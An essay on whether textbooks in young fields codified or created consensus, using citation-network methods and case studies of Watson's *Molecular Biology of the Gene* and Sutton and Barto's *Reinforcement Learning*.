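# When Textbooks Appeared in Young Fields, Before or After Consensus

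## What it means for a textbook to follow or precede consensus

The date of the first textbook is more interesting in a young field than in an old one. In some fields, the textbook that later generations remember appeared after researchers had settled the main ideas. In others it appeared during a dispute, and in a few, before anyone would have recognised a field. Molecular biology, cognitive science, computing, security engineering, machine learning and cybernetics all have such books. For each one, we can ask what researchers agreed on before it, what they agreed on afterwards, and whether the book contributed to the change.

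A textbook can follow consensus, but it may also help produce it. Authors need something to teach, and teachers will not build a course on claims that half their colleagues reject, so some agreement often comes first. But students who learn from the same book come away with the same vocabulary and the same list of problems, whether or not their teachers shared them. The appearance of a textbook is therefore not necessarily evidence that a field has matured, and this applies to the first textbooks on AI safety. Expert reports can have a similar effect. According to adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, reports such as the US Surgeon General's on smoking settle contested questions and sometimes speed up the agreement they announce.

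A textbook has a starting level, an order of learning and, usually, exercises. A monograph sets out one line of research, often the author's own, for readers who already work in the area. A survey article covers a whole literature for specialists who can follow the original papers. A handbook collects commissioned chapters by different authors, and the chapters need not build on one another. A reference work is for looking things up in any order. A curriculum is a plan of courses, which may call for several textbooks or none. These categories can overlap. A monograph may be the set book for graduate seminars for twenty years, for example, and then its use matters more than its author's intention. A field-defining textbook is a teaching book that people in a field credit with naming, bounding, organising or spreading it, whether or not it was the first. This definition has the drawback of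 excluding books that people have forgotten.

### Four layers of agreement

Consensus means that a field's active researchers agree, and that evidence other than the textbook can show it. It has four layers: agreement on the field's name and boundary, its problems, its methods, and its results. A field can have some of these without the others. It is mature when all four are stable enough for newcomers to build on without debating the basics again.

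Sociologists of science have long divided agreement in a similar way. Pfeffer (1993) recounts in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* that in 1972 Lodahl and Gordon asked university scientists to rank seven disciplines by their consensus on "law, theory, and methodology". Pfeffer's own gloss adds agreement on research questions and programmes of study. Neither includes agreement on a field's name or boundaries, presumably because disciplines such as physics and sociology already had named departments. A young field may not yet have an agreed name or boundaries.

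In an invented example set around 1990, acoustic engineers, occupational physicians and a few experimental psychologists all study how noise at night affects sleep. They all record sleepers with electrodes on the scalp, and they accept that a passing train wakes more people than steady traffic of the same average loudness. They agree on methods and results, but they have no common name for their work and no common list of problems. The engineers want quieter bedroom walls, while the psychologists want to know why some people get used to the trains and others never do. Anyone writing a textbook for these three groups could teach the recording technique and the train finding as settled, but would have to invent a name for the field and a list of its problems.

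### Codifying agreement and creating it

A textbook codifies consensus when it sets down in teachable form what researchers already agree on, and creates consensus when it brings about new agreement that would have been slower or different without it. Creating consensus is harder to show. Agreement that follows a book is weak evidence of the book's influence, because it may already have been forming.

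The test is therefore whether agreement would have come later, or differently, without the book. Nobody can rerun the history, but the claim that the book changed the outcome would be weaker if agreement was already growing at the same pace before publication, if a rival author had an unpublished manuscript much like it, or if departments that taught from other material reached the same view in the same years.

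Agreement on something arbitrary is stronger evidence that a textbook shaped the consensus. Suppose the textbook on night noise calls the subject "sleep acoustics", and ten years later all three groups use that name. They could as easily have settled on "noise medicine", so the book, or the lectures behind it, is probably why they agreed. The recordings would have led them to agree about trains even without the book. A single book can codify a field's results and also create its name.

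### Dating agreement without the textbook

Determining whether a textbook came before or after consensus requires a date for the consensus that does not depend on the textbook. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, a paper on how claims harden into accepted facts, lists among the usual signs of acceptance that a claim appears in reviews and textbooks without its rivals. This is a sensible sign of acceptance, but it cannot be used to date consensus relative to a textbook, because every textbook would then follow consensus by definition.

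*Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* shows how easily a textbook can be taken as a sign of consensus. It reports that research on the journal impact factor, a citation score for journals, became much less fragmented during the 1990s and 2000s, then cites the publication of a handbook and an influential textbook to support the view that the area had consolidated. A test of whether that textbook followed consensus would have to rely on the fragmentation scores, which are sufficient evidence without it, because counting the textbook as evidence of consensus would make the test circular.

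Review articles are better evidence of consensus, particularly when authors from different schools of thought begin to treat a claim as background. Research papers that assume the claim without defending it are better still, and so is a loss of interest among journal editors in further confirmations.

Critics' concessions are also evidence of consensus, since critics have a motive to deny it. adams and Light give an example from research on how the children of same-sex couples fare, where most papers report no difference from other children. Two critics objected that claims of consensus were premature because too little of the literature used population-based samples. adams and Light read this as a concession that the literature does agree. That reading is slightly generous, because "premature" can also mean that the consensus does not yet exist, but critics who attack the grounds of an agreement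 usually recognize that it exists.

#### Citation networks

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010) present the most systematic method for finding when a scientific community starts to treat a proposition as a fact, without asking experts. They map the papers on a question as a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is a link. An algorithm then sorts the papers into communities, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers outside the group.

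A score called modularity, written Q, measures how sharply the network divides. It is the share of links that stay inside communities minus the share that would stay inside by chance. With two communities of equal weight, chance alone keeps half the links inside, so

Q = f − 0.5,

where f is the share observed. If the two camps never cite each other, f is 1 and Q is 0.5. If 55 percent of links stay inside, Q is 0.05. *Clusters*, a set of teaching slides on network analysis, pairs these same two values with invented networks, the first for rivalry and the second for consensus.

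Shwed and Bearman followed the score over time and found that the network's internal divisions matter less as consensus forms. They looked first at propositions that scientists now accept, such as that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, and then at two that they classed as contested in 2010, on links between mobile phones and cancer and between vaccines and autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012), a reply to critics, describes climate research as a spiral, in which answers quickly generate new questions, and smoking research in the 1950s as a cycle that kept returning to the same questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat, with scientists responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. The project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants, also describes unexpected disagreement in smoking research during the 1970s, which interviews traced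 to scientists trying to develop a safer cigarette.

In their study of same-sex parenting, adams and Light applied the method to 19,430 publications. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. Low modularity shows that a literature is cohesive but not what it agrees on, so they also read the most-cited tenth of the papers from four periods. They repeated the calculation on smaller sets of papers, starting from the citations in court briefs and a medical consensus statement. The narrower the set, the later consensus seemed to arrive, so a gap of two or three years between a textbook and consensus may be noise.

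Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) argued in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* that the communities the method finds may be specialised subfields rather than opposing camps. They also pointed out that some citations are hostile, and doubted that two papers must disagree if they do not cite each other. Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the communities, and that separating friendly citations from hostile ones would bring back the expert judgment the method was meant to avoid.

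For young fields, the most serious objection is the one about subfields. A growing field tends to split into specialities at about the time it stops arguing over the basics, so a high score is weak evidence of dispute. A long fall to a low score is better evidence of agreement. Small literatures are also a problem. Adams and Light left out the earliest years because a handful of papers could swing the score, but a young field's first textbook tends to appear in those years. The score is also of little use for studying a field's name, which requires looking at the titles of journals, societies and job advertisements.

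#### Comparisons across disciplines

A second body of work compares whole disciplines. Since Auguste Comte in the nineteenth century, scholars have ranked the sciences from astronomy and physics at the top to sociology at the bottom, and have expected more agreement nearer the top. The sociologist Stephen Cole brought together seven years of his empirical comparisons of the natural and social sciences in *The Hierarchy of the sciences?* (Cole 1983). He found no evidence that cognitive consensus differs along the hierarchy, according to *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*. *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli 2010) surveys this evidence and reports that physicists agree about as much as sociologists do when judging their colleagues and one another's research proposals.

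Researchers may disagree about new work to a similar extent in every field, even though physics has thick, uniform textbooks. The usual explanation, as Fanelli describes it, separates the core of a discipline from its frontier. The core is the theories and concepts that a researcher must know in order to contribute. The frontier is where people do new research, most of which others will contradict or forget. The core is far more developed in physics than in sociology.

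Some researchers dispute that the frontiers are alike. Fanelli examined 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis and found that 70.2 percent reported support for it in space science, against 91.5 percent in psychology and psychiatry. He took this as a sign that researchers in softer fields have more room to find what they expect, though the measure is indirect. Evans, Gomez and McFarland analyzed the wording of articles in eight disciplines and also found consistent differences between the hard and social sciences.

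The distinction between core and frontier holds despite this dispute, and it matters for judging whether a textbook came before or after consensus. A quarrel in the journals during the year a textbook appeared is evidence that the book came before consensus only if the quarrel was about something in the book.

Scholars often identify the core by looking in advanced textbooks, which makes the reasoning circular again. Pfeffer collects some measures that avoid this problem. One is the length of dissertations, on the reasoning that people who agree spend fewer pages defining terms. Another is the longest chain of prerequisite courses in a department. A scale built from such indicators correlated above 0.8 with Lodahl and Gordon's survey ranking of seven disciplines. A historian could use old course catalogues to follow the chains year by year, though a popular textbook may itself have lengthened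 them.

### Working out a lag

The lag is the textbook's publication date minus the date at which one can show a given layer of agreement. It is positive when the agreement came first and negative when the textbook did.

Return to the researchers on night noise, and let their textbook appear in 1996. By 1990, review articles by engineers, physicians and psychologists all treat the finding about trains as settled. The name "sleep acoustics" takes longer: only in 2003 do journals and job advertisements from all three groups use it. Then

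lag on results = 1996 − 1990 = +6 years

lag on the name = 1996 − 2003 = −7 years.

The same book followed consensus on one layer and preceded it on another. If the three groups came to share a list of problems in 1998, the lag on problems would be −2 years, which is too small to be reliable because such dates are rough. A negative lag leaves open the possibility that the book created the agreement, but the counterfactual test is needed to determine whether it did. A clearly positive lag rules this out for that layer.

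### Kuhn's expectation

The best-known account of what textbooks do comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, in *The structure of scientific revolutions* (1962). He argued that a scientific community works within a paradigm, a shared set of achievements that determines which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Textbooks pass on the paradigm after the community has accepted it. They do this less by stating rules than by presenting "concrete problem solutions that the profession has come to accept as paradigms", in a passage that the blogger koganbot reproduces in *Kuhn 9*, and by setting students closely related problems to solve with pencil and paper or in the laboratory. Kuhn later called such solved problems exemplars, which students work through and then imitate in research. *“Textbook Science” before and after Structure* (2024) adds that Kuhn regarded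 textbook science both as a misleading reconstruction of how science develops and as a real driver of normal science, the routine research that a paradigm supports. So he thought textbooks did much to maintain agreement but very little to start it. If he was right, a field-defining textbook should have a positive lag on problems, methods and results, and researchers should already have been using its exemplars before the author wrote them up.

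## Codifying agreed concepts in molecular biology, 1965

Molecular biology in the 1960s looks like the best case for Kuhn's view that textbooks record agreement already reached. The field explains heredity and how cells work through large molecules, chiefly DNA, RNA and proteins. Its most famous textbook is *Molecular Biology of the Gene* by James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick in 1953. In the preface, Watson (1965) wrote that "almost all the basic concepts I present are sound". He added that this had not been true five years earlier, when a book for beginners "would have been unwise".

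Watson's dates put the agreement between 1960 and 1965. But he was not a neutral judge of whether the time was right for his own book, so the dates need support from other sources.

### What researchers had settled by 1965

In September 1957, Crick gave a lecture in London on how cells make proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. A gene is a stretch of DNA, which is a chain of four kinds of unit called bases. Crick proposed that the order of the bases determines the order of the amino acids. He also proposed what he called the central dogma, that this information can pass from the nucleic acids, DNA and RNA, into proteins but can never get out.

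Biologists agreed on very little of this at the time. Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, notes that Crick called the direct evidence for the dogma "negligible", and that some biologists did not yet accept that nucleic acids had any part in making proteins. Only one other contribution to the printed proceedings mentioned his new ideas.

Most of the evidence came within four years. In 1961, two teams, one of which included Watson, reported the discovery of messenger RNA, the short-lived copy of a gene that carries its sequence to the ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins. That year François Jacob and Jacques Monod also described the operon, a group of neighbouring bacterial genes that switch on and off together. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei read the first word of the genetic code, also in 1961, by showing that an artificial RNA containing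 only the base uracil makes a cell extract produce a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. Each word is three bases long, and by about 1966 researchers knew what all 64 words meant.

Watson's "five years" fits these dates well. In 1960 the experiments suggested that RNA was an intermediate between genes and proteins, but they pointed to the RNA in ribosomes. A textbook written then would probably have wrongly taught students that ribosomal RNA carries the message.

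These are dates of discovery, though, and agreement usually takes longer. One sign of agreement is that citations of Crick's lecture peaked at 28 in 1962 and dropped to a handful per year after 1970, by Cobb's count. Biologists kept using the ideas, so they probably no longer felt a need to cite them.

In March 1962, Macmillan sent the Indian geneticist Obaid Siddiqi a contract for a molecular genetics book of about 200 to 250 pages, intended for senior and graduate courses (Macmillan, 1962). The referee who later read the manuscript for the publisher saw "little justification for its existence" (*Review of Manuscript "Introduction to Molecular Genetics"*). The referee wrote that some discoveries in the field were only weeks old, which made even a review article difficult to attempt.

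The report lists ten topics that Siddiqi had left out or covered only in part, including the full scheme of the genetic code, the structure of a transfer RNA and new work on how viruses copy their RNA. None of them overturns the double helix, the messenger or the code. The referee describes Siddiqi's account of the double helix as routine "since 1957" and refers to some experiments in the field as "already classical". So a severe critic, writing in the year that Watson's book came out, objected to gaps in the coverage of recent research and took the field's central ideas for granted.

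This is one referee's view, and there was also public dissent. Commoner (1968) attacked the core theory in *Nature* three years after the textbook appeared, in a paper titled *Failure of the Watson–Crick Theory as a Chemical Explanation of Inheritance*. Crick thought Commoner had misunderstood the central dogma, and consensus does not require unanimity.

With these dates, the lags are roughly:

lag on the structure of DNA = 1965 − 1957 = +8 years

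lag on messenger RNA = 1965 − 1961 = +4 years at most

lag on the complete genetic code = 1965 − 1966 = −1 year

The last figure is too small to mean much. Agreement on the main results came before the book, but by less time than its reputation as a summary of settled science might suggest. For messenger RNA, the gap was at most about four years.

### Whether Watson's textbook was the first

The book grew out of ten lectures that Watson had given to introductory biology students at Harvard for six years. He had been teaching the material since about 1959, when he thought a book would still have been unwise. Lecturing that early was less risky than publishing, because a lecturer can correct a mistake the following year, while readers keep learning it from a printed book. Watson had planned about 125 pages, and was still not completely satisfied at four times that length.

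Other books on molecular genetics were available when Watson's textbook appeared in 1965, although the usual story is that there were none. Witkowski and Stillman (2026), in *James D. Watson (1928–2025)*, say that Watson wrote his own because no undergraduate textbook covered the subject when he began lecturing at Harvard, which may well be true of the 1950s. Sager and Ryan (1961), in *Cell Heredity*, then presented genetics as the study of "a class of chemical compounds", and Haggis and colleagues (1964) covered the field in the 401 pages of *Introduction to molecular biology*. William Hayes's *The Genetics of Bacteria and their Viruses* was also in use, and Macmillan's referee considered it the only satisfactory text in the area.

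Watson may still have written the first such textbook for beginners. Cyrus Levinthal, who introduced the series it appeared in, wanted students to learn enough molecular biology at the start that later courses would not have to repeat it. Hayes and Siddiqi were writing for more advanced readers. Siddiqi's contract shows that a large publisher saw a market for a textbook three years before Watson's came out, so someone would have codified these results in the 1960s without Watson.

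### How Watson taught the results

Watson's book differed from its rivals mostly in presentation. Witkowski and Stillman credit it with revolutionizing textbook style and single out its "declarative concept subheadings". Each of these is a full statement rather than the name of a topic, so a student who read only the headings would come away with a list of claims to believe. An author can write this way only if colleagues accept the claims, or if the author is confident that they soon will.

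Macmillan's referee thought some of the illustrations were excellent but otherwise found Watson's book unsatisfactory, because Watson was "content to state facts rather dogmatically without adding any insights". Hayes, by contrast, analysed his topics in detail. The referee wanted a textbook to explain exactly what each experiment proves, what it merely implies and what it cannot address, and gave an experiment by Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl as an example.

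Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria in heavy nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and measured the density of their DNA as the bacteria multiplied. After one generation the DNA formed a single band halfway between heavy and light, as expected if each new double helix keeps one old strand. A thoughtful student might ask why no DNA appears between the heavy and halfway bands, since the cells divide at different times and some must be partway through copying their DNA. According to the referee, most textbooks ignored such questions.

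Archivists at India's National Centre for Biological Sciences list the reviewer as unknown in their record *Reviewer's comments on Siddiqi's manuscript of his book* (1965), and a related item, *1965 Dec McMillan OS Book Review*, is labelled "Anonymous". The December date fits the contents, since the review mentions Robert Holley's structure of a transfer RNA, which came out that March. The reviewer may have been a friend of Hayes or a competitor of Watson's, so the preference for Hayes is only one expert's opinion.

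Watson more or less agreed with the description, however. He wrote in the preface that he often had no room for the experiments behind a fact, and that when he had to choose, he was inclined to state a principle rather than an experimental detail. He explained that he preferred theory and that new laboratory manuals already covered the methods. His book therefore codified the field's results much more than its methods. This fits poorly with Kuhn's view that students learn a science chiefly by working through exemplars. Students of Hayes's book would have come closer to learning that way than students of Watson's.

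Not everything in the book was settled. The Harvard Crimson's *The Molecular Basis of Life* (1970), a review in the student newspaper of Watson's university, says the first edition contained so many predictions and assumptions that it had a "personal, non-textbook character". A year after publication, one biologist reportedly decided that the book was finally becoming up to date. The second edition, published in 1970, was 150 pages longer and corrected some parts that later work had shown to be inaccurate. Watson also added the rolling circle, a new model of how circular DNA copies itself, though one of the researchers who developed it told the newspaper that it might not exist as theorized. By then the book was a standard text, and half a dozen Harvard courses in biology, chemistry and anthropology had still recommended the first edition the year before.

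### The name, the boundary and the problems

The field was already being called "molecular biology" before Watson's textbook appeared. Crick referred to the "central problems of molecular biology" in the published version of his 1957 lecture, and Haggis and colleagues used the term in a title before Watson did. A rival term was "molecular genetics", which Macmillan used in 1962 and The Harvard Crimson still used in 1970. "Molecular biology" was already catching on, though Watson's title may have helped it become the standard term.

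The field's place within biology was less settled, and the textbook argued for a view of it that biologists at large had not accepted. Levinthal wrote in his foreword that molecular biology was not a separate subject and that it could become central to planning the rest of a biology programme. Many biologists would have objected. Witkowski and Stillman recall that Watson's contempt for colleagues who opposed explaining life through molecules contributed to a split in his department at Harvard. In 1970 Watson still hoped that Harvard would make molecular biology the first of two introductory years.

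Watson's textbook both presented problems the field had already agreed on and suggested others for it to take up. Molecular biologists had agreed since the 1950s that they needed to explain how genes act and how nucleic acids copy themselves. In his preface, Watson listed the problems on which he expected hard facts next: the structure of cell membranes, the nature of cancer, how cells become different from one another and how the brain produces thought. Many molecular biologists did turn to cancer, but only partly because of the book. Watson also became director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 1968 and directed its research towards tumour viruses.

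### What Crick's central dogma ruled out

Watson also changed one of the ideas he was passing on. Crick used "information" narrowly, to mean the exact order of the units in a chain, whether bases in a nucleic acid or amino acids in a protein. Each of the three kinds of chain could in principle supply the sequence for a new chain of any kind, including its own, which makes nine possible transfers. Crick explains how he had sorted them in *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology* (1970).

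Of the nine possible transfers of information among DNA, RNA and protein, four had some evidence behind them. Cells copy DNA into DNA and RNA and use RNA to make protein, and some viruses seemed to copy RNA into RNA. Crick knew of no evidence or strong theoretical need for two more, RNA to DNA and DNA directly to protein, but he saw no structural reason to exclude them. He thought the last three, which all start from protein, were impossible. Turning a protein back into RNA or DNA would mean translating from an alphabet of twenty letters into one of four. The machinery for forward translation was so complicated that it was unlikely to run backwards, and nobody had found any sign of separate machinery for the job. Copying protein directly into protein seemed chemically implausible.

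The central dogma covers only the last three. It is a negative claim, that sequence information does not leave protein.

Morange (2008), in *What history tells us XIII. Fifty years of the Central Dogma*, describes Watson's 1965 diagram as a curved arrow from DNA back to itself, an arrow from DNA to RNA and another from RNA to protein. In the text, Watson added that "RNA never acts as a template for DNA". A template is a chain that a cell copies, so this rules out one of the transfers that Crick had left open.

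| Transfer | Crick, 1957–58 | Watson, 1965 | Crick, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA to DNA | Some evidence | Arrow | General |
| DNA to RNA | Some evidence | Arrow | General |
| RNA to protein | Some evidence | Arrow | General |
| RNA to RNA | Some evidence | No arrow | Special |
| RNA to DNA | Possible | Denied in the text | Special |
| DNA to protein | Possible | No arrow | Special |
| Protein to RNA | Impossible | Denied in the text | Unknown |
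| Protein to DNA | Impossible | No arrow | Unknown |
| Protein to protein | Impossible | No arrow | Unknown |

In the last column, "general" transfers can occur in all cells, "special" transfers may occur only in unusual circumstances, such as viral infection, and "unknown" transfers never occur, according to the dogma.

### Reverse transcriptase and "Central dogma reversed"

The difference between the versions became important in 1970. Ten years earlier, the virologist Howard Temin had been studying a virus that causes tumours in chickens. Its genes are RNA, but it changed infected cells permanently, and different strains left them with different shapes. Cells store their genes as DNA, so Temin suspected that the virus's RNA was copied into DNA that stayed in the cell.

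Temin had trouble persuading anyone of his idea. Coffin, who joined his laboratory as a student in 1967, recalls in *50th anniversary of the discovery of reverse transcriptase* (2021) that other scientists treated it with derision. In June 1970, Temin and Satoshi Mizutani and, separately, David Baltimore reported in *Nature* that such viruses carry an enzyme that makes DNA from an RNA template, soon known as reverse transcriptase. Alongside the papers, the journal printed an unsigned commentary, *Central Dogma Reversed* (1970), which Coffin attributes to its cell biology correspondent, John Tooze.

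Crick replied in August that he had never said RNA could not be copied into DNA. He pointed out that something of the kind even followed from his dogma. When an RNA virus multiplies in a cell, if the sequence of the new viral RNA cannot come from protein, the cell must copy it from RNA, either directly or through DNA. But a cell that moved information out of protein, he wrote, would "shake the whole intellectual basis of molecular biology".

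Coffin leaves open whether Crick meant this in the 1950s or only claimed it afterwards. The documents support Crick. His notes, *Ideas on protein synthesis (Oct. 1956)*, in the Wellcome Collection, already contain a definition of the dogma. Cobb describes the accompanying diagram, in which a dotted arrow marks transfer from RNA to DNA as possible. The published lecture also allows transfers from nucleic acid to nucleic acid. As Morange concludes, reverse transcriptase contradicted only the version of the dogma in Watson's textbook.

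It is harder to say whether that version held back research. Baltimore, in *The Treasure Under the Right Stone*, recalls that DNA to RNA to protein "so completely dominated thinking" in 1970 that the discovery was a great surprise. Coffin is certain that a large majority of scientists took every step to be irreversible, but Morange attributes the opposition to Temin's lack of clear experimental support. Some of the evidence was weak. In one experiment, Temin looked for viral RNA sticking to matching DNA from infected cells, and the result rested on three radioactive counts per minute, against about 1.2 from uninfected cells.

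Morange's explanation fits the timing better. The scepticism began before the textbook existed and ended almost at once when good evidence arrived. Temin (1977) wrote that the 1970 papers led to "immediate acceptance" of his hypothesis. Strong believers in a dogma would presumably have held out for longer. The year after Temin set out his hypothesis in full, Watson's preface thanked him for reading part of the manuscript. Watson did not say which chapters Temin had read, only that he had sometimes disagreed with his readers.

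### What students still learn from the arrows

Watson's version of the central dogma persisted after the discovery that contradicted it. In 2003, Crick heard that the biologist Phillip Sharp would give a talk on exceptions to the central dogma. Crick wrote to him that there were none, only exceptions to Watson's incorrect version, and suggested that Sharp call it "Watson's Dogma", according to Cobb's *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood* (Asimov Press, 2024). *Generalizing the central dogma as a cross-hierarchical principle of biology* still attributes the common misreading to textbooks.

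Students have trouble with the diagram even when reverse transcriptase isn't involved. Wright, Fisk and Newman (2014), in *DNA → RNA*, asked 128 undergraduates what the arrow between DNA and RNA means. It stands for transcription, in which the cell builds a new RNA molecule using the DNA as a template and leaves the DNA unchanged. Thirty-six percent either described DNA turning chemically into RNA or thought that the RNA existed before transcription began. Wright and colleagues also found that the diagram did not lead students to think about information, and they warn that it can be counterproductive unless teachers explain what it stands for. Watson also thought in 1954 that DNA might be chemically converted into RNA, before he decided that it served as a template.

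The study tested a diagram that appears in many textbooks, so its results cannot show how much of the confusion came from Watson's diagram. The sequence from DNA to RNA to protein was older than his book. Cobb traces it to André Boivin in 1949 and Alexander Dounce in 1953, and the phrase "DNA makes RNA makes protein" to Jean Brachet in 1960. Watson taught this sequence to beginners as the central dogma and added a prohibition that no experiment supported.

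Most biologists and their students learned the central dogma as Watson's three arrows, although Crick's own definition of the term had been in print since October 1957. This is the clearest sign that Watson's textbook shaped agreement as well as recording it. Biologists would have agreed about messenger RNA and the code without the book because the experimental evidence was so strong, but no experiment required them to use Crick's term for Watson's arrows.

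## Unifying scattered research in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a machine or an animal can learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It grew out of separate groups in psychology, control engineering and artificial intelligence. Unlike the biologists Watson wrote for, these groups mostly did not read one another's papers, and they often used different words for the same things. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 1998) gave them a common textbook.

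A unifying book presents results that separate communities already accept as parts of one problem, in one notation. It codifies those results, but if the shared problem is new to most readers, it can also create agreement on what the field is about.

### Three strands of research

One of the strands Sutton and Barto describe in their first chapter comes from the psychology of animal learning. In 1911, Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a given situation if satisfaction follows, and less likely if discomfort does. Some early computer scientists built machines on this principle. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie described a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes. Each box represented a position and held coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator drew a bead at random to pick each move, then added or removed beads after the game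 according to the result.

Another strand is optimal control, the problem of steering a system over time to minimise or maximise some measure of its behaviour. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, works out how good each state is from the states that can follow it. It needs a complete model of the system and mostly involved no learning.

The third strand, temporal-difference learning, adjusts an earlier prediction towards a later one without waiting for the final outcome. Arthur Samuel used the idea in a checkers program in 1959, apparently without knowing of any link to animal learning. In the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) recall that they were finishing a method of this kind in 1981 when they found that Ian Witten had already published one in 1977.

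They date the merging of the strands to the late 1980s, and above all to Chris Watkins's work of 1989. That date comes from the textbook, so it needs independent support. Two works from 1996, a book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis and a survey by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore, already treat the material as one subject. This gives

lag on results = 1998 − 1996 = +2 years at least.

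### One notation for three kinds of method

In the common framework, an agent is in a state s, takes an action, receives a number r as its reward and arrives in a new state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on under its policy, with later rewards multiplied by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Values therefore obey the Bellman equation:

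v(s) = expected value of [r + γv(s′)].

A learner does not know the true values and keeps estimates, V. The temporal-difference method corrects an estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α, the step size, sets how far the estimate moves.

Take a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step until it escapes. With γ = 1, the value of a square is minus the expected number of steps to the exit. Suppose that V(s) = −10, that the robot moves to a square with V(s′) = −6, and that α = 0.1. Then

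V(s) ← −10 + 0.1 × [−1 − 6 + 10] = −10 + 0.3 = −9.7.

The bracketed term, +3, is the temporal-difference error. The old estimate put the exit ten steps away, but after one step it seems to be only six more away, so the estimate was probably too pessimistic.

The other methods fit the same template but replace r + γV(s′) with a different target. A Monte Carlo method waits until the robot escapes and uses the total reward it received. If the robot needed twelve steps from s, the target is −12. Dynamic programming averages over every possible next square, without using experience. If the floor is slippery and the robot reaches the square worth −6 with probability 0.8 and one worth −11 with probability 0.2, the target is 0.8 × (−7) + 0.2 × (−12) = −8, and the method sets V(s) directly to this value.

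| Method | Closest strand | What it needs | New V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | Optimal control | A full model of the maze | −8.0 |
| Monte Carlo | Trial and error | A finished run | −10.2 |
| Temporal difference | Temporal difference | One step | −9.7 |

Michie's matchboxes were close to a Monte Carlo method, since he updated them only after a whole game. The shared notation also makes intermediate methods easy to see. A learner can add up the actual rewards for n steps and then use its estimate for the rest. This gives the temporal-difference method when n is 1 and Monte Carlo when n covers the whole run. Sutton and Barto developed these intermediate methods in a part of the 1998 edition called "A Unified View".

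They also wrote that the problem in their framework "defines the field of reinforcement learning", and that any method suited to solving it belongs to the field. This definition made all of optimal control a kind of reinforcement learning. They admitted this felt "a little unnatural", because almost all optimal control methods assume complete knowledge of the system.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had instead called the subject *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, meaning dynamic programming combined with neural networks. Agreement on the name came slowly. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, were still writing about "approximate dynamic programming", and the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook lists that term as current. The notation never became fully uniform either. In 2018, Sutton and Barto regretted that some writers label the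 reward for an action at time t with t and others with t + 1.

### Why the less mathematical book became the standard entry

Sutton and Barto called the 1996 book excellent, recommended it to readers who wanted more mathematics, and thanked both of its authors for reading drafts of their own book. Meanwhile, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) had covered much of the same material for researchers in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning*, whose references include Samuel's checkers program, learning automata and robot juggling. So this research would have been brought together in print without Sutton and Barto, though perhaps under another name and for fewer readers.

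Andrew (1998), however, called the textbook "the first comprehensive account" of the approach in a review for *Kybernetes*. He either did not know of *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* or did not think it covered the same subject.

The obvious explanation for the textbook's success is that more people could read it. It requires only elementary probability, such as the expectation of a random variable, and avoids the theorem-proof format. It has exercises and a plan for a one-semester course, with advice on which chapters to use in courses on neural networks or planning. It was also easy to get, because the full text of the first edition was online by 2005 and Sutton and Barto posted drafts of the second as they wrote it. Their 2015 draft was among the readings for a psychology course at Stanford, which would have been unlikely to assign *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*.

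There is good evidence that the book was widely adopted. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, called it "still the standard reference in the field" and counted more than 75,000 citations. A general AI textbook lists it first among four introductions in its *References and Further Reading*, and the list is neither alphabetical nor chronological.

The citation count is weaker evidence that the book built the field. In 1998, Sutton and Barto put the number of active researchers in the hundreds, so most of the citations probably came later, after others had combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. In Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), the two recall that their approach was out of fashion for much of their careers. Researchers who joined the field later already had a readable book by two of its founders.

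The second edition, about twice as long as the first, added chapters on psychology and neuroscience, which Barto and Sutton had previously left to others. By then, neuroscientists had noticed that dopamine-releasing brain cells behave much like the temporal-difference error. In March 2025, Barto and Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for the foundations of reinforcement learning. ACM described their textbook as "perhaps equally influential" as the research. Award announcements usually contain generous praise, but they rarely rank a textbook that high.

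### Goals as a single number

Critics object that unification also made some debatable assumptions standard, above all that a single number can express any goal. In 1998, Sutton and Barto conceded that this "might at first appear limiting" but said it had worked well in practice. In an exercise, they asked students whether they could think of clear exceptions.

By 2018 the convention had become a named claim, the reward hypothesis, which Sutton had put forward in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. The 2018 edition kept the exercise. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) calls the hypothesis a "key tenet" and credits its wording to the 1998 book, but the section on goals in that book makes a weaker claim and does not contain the sentence.

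The single-number reward also predates Sutton and Barto's work. It came with the Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step decisions that Bellman introduced in 1957. There were alternatives, including a method for learning with several criteria that researchers published in the same year as the textbook, but students who began with Sutton and Barto would have met the single number first.

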